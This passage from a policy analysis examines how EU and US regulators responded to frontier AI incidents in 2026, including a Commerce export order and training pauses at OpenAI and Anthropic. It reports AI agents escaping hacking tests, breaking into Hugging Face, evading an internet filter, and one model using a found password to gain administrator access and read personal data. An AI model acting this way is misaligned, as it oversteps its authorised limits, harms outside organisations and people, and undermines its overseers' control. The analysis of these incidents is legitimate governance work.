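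If that is correct, OpenAI might have had no duty to report the same attack if internal models alone had carried it out. That would be a serious gap in a law meant to cover loss of control, since a model may be most dangerous before its developer has finished adding safeguards. Herbosch would extend reporting to near misses and to unreleased models whose actions have a substantial effect in the EU. He also suggests protecting companies that report from penalties, as aviation regulators do. The think tank cep also borrows from aviation, proposing independent accident investigators because the public still knows only what the two companies involved chose to disclose (cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*).

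A wider duty still wouldn't help with incidents that a developer hasn't noticed. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in November that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, and that her officials had learned of some cases from the press.

### The first requests and the first decision

The AI Office began using its new powers within a month. It sent the first letters on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported the letters on the 26th in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. In one set of letters, the office asked leading developers about security, outside testing and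 how they monitor models after release. It sent the other set to the companies that hadn't published their training-data summaries. A company that gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer risks a fine.

OpenAI and Anthropic also received requests about their agents' attacks on other organizations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). It also asked how they had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

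By early December the Commission had announced no fines under the model rules and no finding that a frontier developer had broken them. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

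The companies' best defence is probably that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on sale. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that experts therefore doubt the Act covers the summer's attacks. A Commission official told Euronews that the Act could apply if a model escapes from its test environment and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggested instead treating the escapes as evidence that the companies had failed to assess risks properly.

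The first formal decision would show which of these arguments the Commission is prepared to defend. A fine for a late or incomplete report would improve accountability but would not change testing. If the Commission ordered a developer to contain its agents better during internal tests, it would be applying the Act to development, and the developer might have to postpone some training until it complied. If it closed the cases because of the research exemption, developers would learn that European law barely applies to their most capable models until release, and they might keep those models internal for longer.

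OpenAI or Anthropic could challenge a decision in the EU's courts, much as OpenAI did in Rome. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, so the Commission may prefer a modest fine to an order that interferes with research. The size of a first fine would therefore be weaker evidence of the rules' effect than whether the developer had to change its tests while it appealed.

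## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026

The US Commerce Department acted much faster in June 2026 than the European Commission did later that year. One letter from the department led Anthropic to shut off its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer worldwide on the day the letter arrived. The models had been out for three days, and both were available again by 1 July.

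Of the seven cases, this one should support the belief argument best. The order was sudden, had an effect everyone could see, affected a leading company, and came from an administration that had promised to leave AI developers alone. But the administration was already in a separate dispute with Anthropic, which makes the lesson harder to interpret.

### The Pentagon dispute

The earlier dispute was about whether Anthropic restricted its models too much. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon remove a company's products from its systems and stop contractors from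 using them in defense work.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, so the company had to sue in two courts, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief. A federal judge in San Francisco blocked one designation on 26 March, and the court ruled it unlawful in August. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer "some irreparable harm" (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026)). On 25 September the appeals court upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority didn't question Anthropic's motives, but held that the law concerns only a company's conduct and that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label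 Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)).

The designation worked against anyone who wants developers to put firmer limits on their models. It also failed to make Anthropic drop the two limits that provoked it, and the company lost the defense work.

### From the launch to the shutdown

On 2 June Trump signed the executive order that asks developers to show new models to the government. He had been due to sign a draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns (BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026)). The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework (Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026)). Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was powerful enough to be covered, give officials access for up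 to 30 days, and work with them to choose the "trusted partners" that would get the model first. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were covered, using classified tests of their hacking abilities.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organizations that use it to defend computer systems.

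Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic, then raised concerns that users could bypass Fable's safeguards. The administration says Anthropic did not take these concerns seriously (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that barred it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone but kept its other models available.

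Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. The following Monday, Reuters saw a copy of the letter, which said officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models (Dawn). Senior technical staff from Anthropic met Commerce officials in Washington the same day.

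On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and for its own foreign employees. Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols and releases for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

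### How a private letter became binding at once

Export controls normally work through published lists of goods, software and technology that companies need a licence to send abroad. The Commerce Department can also privately tell a company, in an "is-informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China.

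Commerce doesn't have to publish the letter or persuade a judge before the letter takes effect. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, testified in July that Commerce also doesn't need the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global (2026)). The company has to obey the letter before contesting it, because a violation can bring civil and criminal penalties.

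The order applied inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports", under which sharing controlled technology with a foreign national counts as an export, even if that person works in the same building. The rule makes sense for blueprints that a visiting engineer might memorize, but a company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users must know every user's nationality to comply.

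Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. One is a power in a 2018 law to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when an item might reach a foreign military intelligence service. The law firm identifies three ways in which the letter went beyond past practice:

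- It seems to treat the model itself as controlled technology, not just its weights or source code.
- It treats remote access to a model as an export. Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not one, and a bill in Congress would give it that power.
- It covers every foreign person in the world, although the regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries.

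These are serious grounds for a legal challenge, but no court ruled on them. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to throw out the order. It dropped the case once it could use the models again (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026)). An order that lasts less than three weeks will usually end before a court can decide whether it was lawful, so Commerce could use the same power again without knowing whether a court would uphold it.

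### The request to OpenAI

While Fable 5 was still offline, the White House asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, in stages. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The request came from the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview.

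OpenAI had already shown officials what GPT-5.6 could do. On 26 June it gave the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and on 9 July it released the model to the public. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and said it should not become the long-term default.

### Days lost to customers and to research

Fable 5 was unavailable for almost 19 days. The approved American organizations lost access to Mythos 5 for about two weeks, and foreign organizations lost it for longer. GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after its first partners got it, but the government's request may not have caused all of that wait. OpenAI and Anthropic had both earlier chosen to limit their most capable cyber models to selected partners, so OpenAI might have held a short preview even without the request.

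None of this shows that either company trained its next model more slowly. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published the day Lutnick lifted the controls, describes better safeguards and new cooperation with officials but mentions no postponed training run. OpenAI had released its next model, GPT-6 Astra, by September. Still, outsiders might not have noticed a delay of a few days, and the order could have caused one in two ways.

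The first is lost revenue. If Anthropic had sold nothing for 19 days, it would have lost about 5 percent of a year's revenue. That would have set the company back less than three weeks, assuming that revenue paid for all of its computing, that no investor replaced the loss, and that its computing budget would otherwise have tripled over the year, as in the earlier example. The real loss was probably far smaller, because customers could use Anthropic's other models and many pay by subscription.

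The second is the ban on Anthropic's own foreign employees using the new models, the part of the order closest to a restriction on development. Anthropic has not said how many researchers this affected or how much they relied on the models. As an invented example, if 40 percent of researchers were foreign nationals and each worked 10 percent more slowly for the 14 days before Lutnick exempted them, the company would lose 0.4 × 0.1 × 14 = 0.56 days of research. If losing access halved their productivity, the loss would be 2.8 days. The same order would therefore slow a company whose models did most of its research more than one whose staff used them mainly as assistants. Lutnick gave no sign that he wanted to slow research, and he exempted the employees before he let the public use Fable 5 again.

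### Safeguards and new habits

The order led to a change in safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for signs of misuse, and says it blocks the reported bypass in more than 99 percent of cases. There is good evidence that the order caused this change, because Anthropic built the classifier with the government during the negotiations and in response to the report that had prompted the order. But Anthropic might have fixed the problem without an order, since developers regularly patch such weaknesses.

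It is less clear how much safer this made anyone. Anthropic says the bypass gave users nothing they couldn't already get from weaker public models, and the new classifier blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic has an obvious interest in presenting the problem as minor. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's own testing body, found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, Commerce needs to explain why a worldwide ban was justified despite those safeguards. It might argue that even a small chance of misuse was too great with a model this capable.

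Anthropic doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before the launch, so the order can't have been the reason. Without that date, the increase would look like strong evidence that the order had changed the company's priorities.

Anthropic's consultation with the government also began before the order. The company had worked with US officials for nearly two years on testing models before release, and the government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. After the order, Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to important models and their safeguards, have its technical staff work alongside them, and set aside a significant amount of computing power for government tests and research. The computing promise is harder to fake than a statement of goodwill, since computing power is what the company most needs for its own work.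 However, Anthropic didn't say how much it would provide.

Anthropic also began writing a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating how serious a bypass is. The draft scores four things: how much ability the user gains beyond existing tools, how many different tasks the bypass works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. One source told Axios that a shared scale might have prevented the June order, because the company and the government would have had an agreed way to judge the report (*Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*).

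It is hard to tell whether the executive order or the directive led OpenAI to consult the White House. Trump's order had called for a voluntary process about three weeks earlier, and the directive had just taken a competitor's best product offline overnight. Kessler evidently thinks the directive matters. When Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could get the next company to come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread.

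### How investors reacted

Four members of Congress from both parties warned Lutnick on 18 June that his order might set a precedent for investors as well as developers (Members of Congress' *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). This is what the funding argument predicts. Investors who had assumed the government would never suddenly recall a model now had an example of it doing so, and a rule that officials apply by private letter is very uncertain. Similar uncertainty had deterred investors in Europe and China.

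There is little sign that it did so here. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares in June, so nobody can run a direct event study. OpenAI was considering delaying its stock market listing around the time of the GPT-5.6 request. But Semafor, citing The New York Times, linked its hesitation to the volatile debut of SpaceX shares and an unsettled market, and suggested that the timing might be coincidental.

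Anthropic's listing in November is the best evidence against a lasting effect. Public investors still valued the company very highly about five months after the government had disabled its best product, though the risk may have lowered the price slightly. By then they also knew that the recall had lasted less than three weeks, which may have mattered more to them than the order.

### What people learned from it

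The 12 June order showed that the US government was willing to restrict a leading AI product. But officials could issue it easily, without a vote, published reasons or approval from a judge, and Lutnick reversed it within weeks. As in the earlier example of an easy step followed by a quick reversal, the order is weak evidence of whether the government would do something harder, such as halting a training run for months.

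Observers also disagreed about whether the order was about AI. Just Security noted speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out because of the Pentagon dispute. The request to OpenAI helps test this. Suppose an observer gives equal odds to two views, that the government will restrict any leading developer whose model alarms it, or that it will restrict only companies it is already fighting. If she thinks the order against Anthropic was twice as likely on the second view, her confidence in the first falls from 50 to 33 percent. If she then thinks a request to OpenAI, which had no such dispute, was five times as likely on the first view, her confidence in that view rises to 71 percent. She should lower that figure a little because OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received a legal order after one.

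The companies' statements are weaker evidence. Anthropic repeated its earlier position that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law. Altman called OpenAI's negotiations "a very productive process" after the government had permitted, or at least not objected to, the release of GPT-5.6. He had also said he didn't like the government choosing customers (The Indian Express, 2026). The criticism is more credible because he had more to lose by making it. He added that companies now need to be confident in their safety claims, "because otherwise the world is going to get uncomfortable very fast".

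US allies had the clearest reason to revise their expectations, because their businesses and government bodies lost access without warning just as the US government was growing more concerned about AI-assisted hacking. In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national defense and that the US has now shown it can revoke that access within days. They don't think most countries can respond by training their own frontier models, because the cost multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year and two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power. They recommend that allies negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers they control, share regional facilities and keep open-weight models in reserve.

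Woodward and Rogoyski are academics in Britain, so their paper shows what allied governments have reason to conclude, not what they have decided. European officials were still seeking access to Mythos in July, which suggests they hadn't given up on American models. But if allies do take the paper's advice, the order will have pushed some demand towards open-weight models, and most of the best ones are Chinese.

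People who wanted more regulation felt both relief and frustration. Asad Ramzanali, a technology official under President Biden, told Axios that the administration's recent efforts were right given the circumstances, but that the country should never have been in this position. In November, Hashim still considered the executive branch too capricious to rely on, and Kornbluh believed it had promised the industry impunity. The order did not end the belief that companies would escape regulation, since a close observer held that belief five months after Lutnick's letter.

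### Objections to discretionary power

Critics in both parties objected that the government never published the order or explained it properly. The four members of Congress sent Lutnick 12 questions, including what evidence he had, whether he had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem, whether other models had the same abilities, and who would decide when to restore access. They also asked whether the department had skipped a public-notice process that the law requires before it controls an emerging technology. A developer that can't answer such questions doesn't know what it must do to avoid the next order, so secrecy makes the order less effective at improving safeguards, in addition to reducing accountability.

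Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the department's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", after The Wall Street Journal had reported that Amazon's chief executive raised the issue with the White House. When asked who had done the analysis, he named CAISI. Keeping an evaluation unpublished may be justified when the details would help hackers, but officials could have given Anthropic the evidence in writing or published a general standard. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could publish technical thresholds for models of concern, so that every developer would know whether its models were covered. The government may not have the staff to apply such a standard well. CAISI's annual budget is $15 million, and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that it needs $84 million to do the work assigned to it in Trump's AI plan.

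Another objection is that officials were choosing which companies could use a product. Early access to a model that finds software flaws is valuable because a bank or power company can repair its systems before attackers get a similar tool. Lutnick's letter of 26 June let him change the list of approved organizations at any time. There is no evidence that he used this power to reward friends of the administration, but outsiders cannot check without published criteria.

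In July, a White House official denied that the government approves or rejects releases, telling CNBC that cooperation was voluntary and that companies still decided when and how widely to release their models (Reporter.gr). This is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's statement on 30 June that his staff had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*), or with what Altman told OpenAI's staff. The official may have meant only the process under the June executive order, which states that its section on AI models authorizes no mandatory licensing or permits. But the order also leaves agencies' powers under other laws intact, and Lutnick used one of those. A company can therefore legally decline the review and still receive a letter under those powers three days after its launch.

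Sacks made the objection about China after the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. He called the model's performance worrying and warned that the US could lose its lead through too much bureaucracy. He is now an investor, so he has a financial interest as well as a political one. The June order can't be the reason Kimi K3 is so good, because Moonshot must have done most of the work before Lutnick wrote his letter. American customers who lost Fable 5 could also switch to another American model.

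Kimi K3 is more of a problem for the order's own purpose. Washington can't recall an open-weight model by sending its developer an order, so if one could do what officials feared from Fable 5, keeping Fable 5 offline would protect very little. In July, Kimi K3 could not yet do this for the most serious attacks. In the British and American tests that Woodward and Rogoyski describe, it achieved the most damaging kind of break-in on none of 41 tasks, while the best closed models averaged about 20 with their safeguards turned off. But it did complete a simulated attack on a company network in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. An order like Lutnick's can give defenders time until open models catch up, which estimates that summer put at four to seven months for cyber tasks.

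The government's denial would be easier to judge if a leading developer declined the voluntary review and released a powerful model. The government's account would look accurate if officials did not intervene, but another letter would suggest that the review is mandatory in practice.

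## The training pauses and delays of July to November 2026

The June order kept Anthropic's best models from customers, but it didn't visibly slow the training of their successors. Over the next five months, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or postponed some of their training. If government pressure caused this, it is the strongest evidence in the seven cases that such pressure can slow frontier development.

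Under the weakened policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026, it would no longer pause for inadequate safeguards if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor. In June it offered to slow down only if every rival did the same, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on the blog Tech Trenches. By late October it had decided to delay its next model without waiting for its rivals. The February policy had made such a delay seem unlikely, so something probably changed in between.

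### What stopped, and when

The first pauses came after July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a hacking test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Several of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage after pretraining in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success.

| Made public | Company | What stopped | Reason given |
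|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, for two weeks, and its largest planned run, until 28 August | Security and alignment |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and riskier training environments, for several weeks | Security and alignment |
| 25 September | OpenAI | Most training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models | Agents had evaded restrictions |
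| 28 September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| 26 October | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, from November to January | Protection of model weights, and later also alignment |
| 30 November | Anthropic | General release of some newer models | Safeguards had to catch up |

OpenAI's August pause was narrower than some headlines suggested. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped. But OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after restarting its largest training run.

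The September pause was broader. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

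Anthropic had similar failures. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* summarises the account in the company's share filing. During hacking tests with an outside partner, an error left the test environment connected to the internet. Four models reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One model, while working on an impossible task, found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system, and read someone's personal data. Anthropic then suspended some tests and paused the riskier training environments.

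### Why OpenAI paused

Safety incidents are the best explanation for OpenAI's pauses. By 20 July, OpenAI knew about the attack on Hugging Face, and it knew about the chatbot incident before it announced the September pause. It also stopped work that resembled what had gone wrong. For example, after an agent misused its internet access during training, OpenAI stopped training and tests that involved tools. A general wish to please officials would not explain that choice as well.

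Official pressure may plausibly have been a second cause. Axios reported that the FTC had opened its industry-wide investigation before OpenAI disclosed the attack. OpenAI had also just released GPT-5.6 in stages at the White House's request, so it knew officials were paying attention. But no conclusive evidence has surfaced that pressure contributed to the pause, and OpenAI might have paused in the same way if no government had been watching.

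Earlier incidents make it harder to say that the danger alone was enough to make OpenAI pause. In May, OpenAI's agents flooded the software registry RubyGems, and the company announced no comparable pause. It may not have known all the facts then, and the July attack was more serious. Hugging Face had also disclosed the July attack publicly. If that publicity affected OpenAI's decision, the company may have been worried partly about what officials would do.

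A shortage of computing power could also have contributed. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* on 11 September that heavy use of Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Pausing training could free chips for existing customers. But a chip shortage doesn't explain why OpenAI restricted its own use of tools or shelved a finished product, so it more likely just made a pause easier to accept.

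Before the chatbot incident in September, Altman had also told staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies. Siddiqui links this to breaches by AI agents, warnings from former researchers and resignations. The company's leaders were therefore already considering a slowdown when the incident happened, perhaps partly because of pressure from staff.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a simpler case. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release after internal tests. A model that goes beyond its instructions is reason enough to delay a release. OpenAI may also have feared another intervention like the June order, but there is no direct evidence that this was the deciding reason.

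### The White House accord came too late

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

The accord can't explain the August pause, and OpenAI had announced the September pause several days before the signing. Negotiations might have influenced OpenAI earlier, but the accord's known terms don't require anyone to stop training. The accord came early enough to affect Anthropic's decision about its next model, but it gives no obvious reason to delay a model.

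Some of the influence ran from the companies to the government. On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Altman promised to match this. The accord later advocated similar steps across the industry, as Amodei notes in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

### Why Anthropic postponed its next model

Anthropic told investors on 26 October that it had "recently" decided to delay pretraining for more than a month. It made that decision before Democrats won Congress, before California published its proposals for emergency shutdowns, and before Bonta sued OpenAI, so none of these events can have directly caused it. Anthropic may still have expected new laws, since pressure for them had been growing all summer.

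Other official acts came early enough to have influenced a security delay. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to shut off two models in June, the EU requested information in August, and the FTC sent its document demands in mid-October. When Lutnick lifted the June order, Anthropic had also promised to look for security risks and cooperate with the government on future models. Official influence is therefore plausible, but nothing public shows that the promise covered weight protection or that officials asked for a later training date.

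Anthropic denies that any incident caused the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage from Amodei's essay that describes the delay as a proactive decision to require better security and alignment for the next generation. Amodei adds that there was no credible concern that an incident had occurred. He has a reason to present the decision this way, because a company looks more responsible if it delays before an accident than after one. The denial doesn't apply to the pauses Anthropic announced in August, which followed its own failed tests. Those failures are enough to explain the August pauses, which show no sign of government pressure.

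Amodei may simply have become more worried about AI, which could explain why Anthropic's behavior had changed since February. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that safety work needed time to keep up. But the essay followed a summer of inquiries, hacks and resignations, so outsiders can't easily separate the effect of his view of the technology from that of the public reaction to it.

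The share filing is some evidence that fear of regulation mattered. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warned that a serious incident at any frontier company could lead to "sweeping regulatory responses" that would hurt its business. Better protection against theft would make one kind of incident less likely. However, the filing devotes 93 pages to risks, and lawyers tend to list almost anything that could go wrong. Anthropic would probably have included this warning whether or not fear of regulation influenced its training schedule.

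Liability similarly doesn't explain the change very well. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that Anthropic warned investors it could face lawsuits over harm from its models. A summer of failed tests gave the company more reason to avoid such harm, but the threat of lawsuits already existed in February.

The stock market listing could have encouraged either caution or speed. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on 19 November, and a theft of its weights just beforehand would have been disastrous. But it told investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. The listing explains why the public learned about the delay in October better than it explains the delay itself. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic did move something, because a false statement in a share filing carries legal risk, even though outsiders never saw the original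 date.

Lack of money is an unlikely cause. Zvi Mowshowitz calculates from the filing, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow in the first half of the year. It had made enormous commitments to buy computing, but with that much cash it could have afforded to start on time.

Anthropic's share price doesn't clearly show how investors viewed the delay. Tech Trenches reports that the shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of 30 November, but the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy. Amodei's essay also contained other market news. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell after he wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own. Anthropic had also been listed for less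 than two weeks, too little time to estimate how its shares normally move with the market.

Of these pauses and delays, the hold on general releases is the one most plausibly connected to government pressure. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic is waiting for its misuse classifiers to improve, and the June order was about whether users could bypass this kind of safeguard. The company would naturally want to avoid another such order. But it had already held back its Mythos model from February to June, before the order, so its own caution could also explain the new hold. The influence of government pressure is therefore plausible but unproven.

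### How much progress a pause costs

Delaying pretraining by six weeks usually sets a developer back by less than six weeks. Anthropic continued smaller experiments, and Amodei concedes that these will make up for some of the lost time, though far from all of it. Suppose half of the improvement between two models comes from better methods and half from a larger training run. If the run starts six weeks late and research on methods continues at two thirds of its normal speed, the methods fall two weeks behind and the run six. Since each accounts for half of the improvement, the developer loses four weeks in total.

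The developer can also use the chips to serve more customers, improve an existing model or test ideas for the delayed run. If those tests prevent a failed run or make training more efficient, the next model may arrive less than six weeks late.

The delayed run can also be larger. A developer whose computing power triples every year has about 13.5 percent more after six weeks, and could use the extra power to train a better model than it had planned. Customers would still have to wait, but the model might be as good as anyone would have expected by that later date. The developer falls behind permanently only if it also scales back later models or starts them late.

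Moving staff could have a more lasting effect than the delay. Mynavi News reports that dozens of Anthropic's technical employees, mainly from the teams that handle reinforcement learning, pretraining and running the models, have moved to safety and related work, and that more than 100 others are following. If they stay there after January, Anthropic will have fewer people improving capabilities even while it trains at full speed. It could offset this by hiring or by having its models do more of the research.

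A delay could also set a developer back further than it first appears. If each model helps to build its successor, a late model slows the next round of research. Mowshowitz reads the share filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to complete this loop, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't.

Anthropic's new waiting period applies to this loop. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security research. The wait delays capabilities research by a little over two days if the new model would speed that research up by 20 percent, and by seven days if it would double the speed.

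The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the waiting period is hopelessly short (Häggström 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). He had earlier compared Amodei's policy to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour, when the driver should stop. After seeing the 14-day figure, he changed the 50 to 85. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate the start of recursive self-improvement from extremely powerful AI. Six waiting periods would delay that AI by at most 84 days, and by less if research continued with the older models.

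A delay at one company may delay the whole frontier by less. If the leading developer postpones a model by six weeks and its nearest rival is four weeks behind, a model of that quality arrives only four weeks late. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI's pause in September may have strengthened the combined effect, since one of the companies best placed to overtake Anthropic was also slowing down.

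Outsiders will struggle to detect any of this. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by roughly ten points a year, so six weeks of progress amounts to little more than one point, well within the margin of error for a single model. Anthropic also kept releasing models it had already trained: Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and new versions of Fable and Mythos in November. Those releases don't show that the delay was fake, because the postponed model wouldn't have been ready by then.

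### What Amodei and Altman proposed

On 30 November Amodei called for a federal law based on five principles:

1. Companies should assess risks before training or using a new frontier model internally, as well as before releasing it, and should disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders should test and audit models, and officials should be able to block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
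3. Independent evaluators should work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
4. Companies should normally wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and the responsible agency should be able to extend the wait.
5. Officials should be able to stop the training or deployment of any model that reaches a set level of capability without adequate safeguards.

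The fifth principle could have justified Anthropic's own delay. If a government agency had set a standard for protecting weights, it could have blocked the November run until Anthropic met that standard. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei also considered limiting the computing power companies may use to increase capability, but preferred to tie progress to safeguards. A limit on computing would slow every company, however careful. Tying progress to safeguards would let a company with good safeguards continue, so it depends much more on whether officials can judge those safeguards.

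Amodei thinks a full pause in development is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can develop it safely. Mowshowitz, whose commentary is generally sympathetic to regulation, objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei never explains why he is confident about safety. Mowshowitz also reports that companies aren't giving their embedded evaluators the full access they promised, because they want to protect trade secrets. If so, the third principle would need legal force even at the companies that volunteered for it.

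Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, followed Amodei a few hours later with *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, which developers could raise as safety methods improved. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can reliably monitor what a model is doing. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published eight days earlier.

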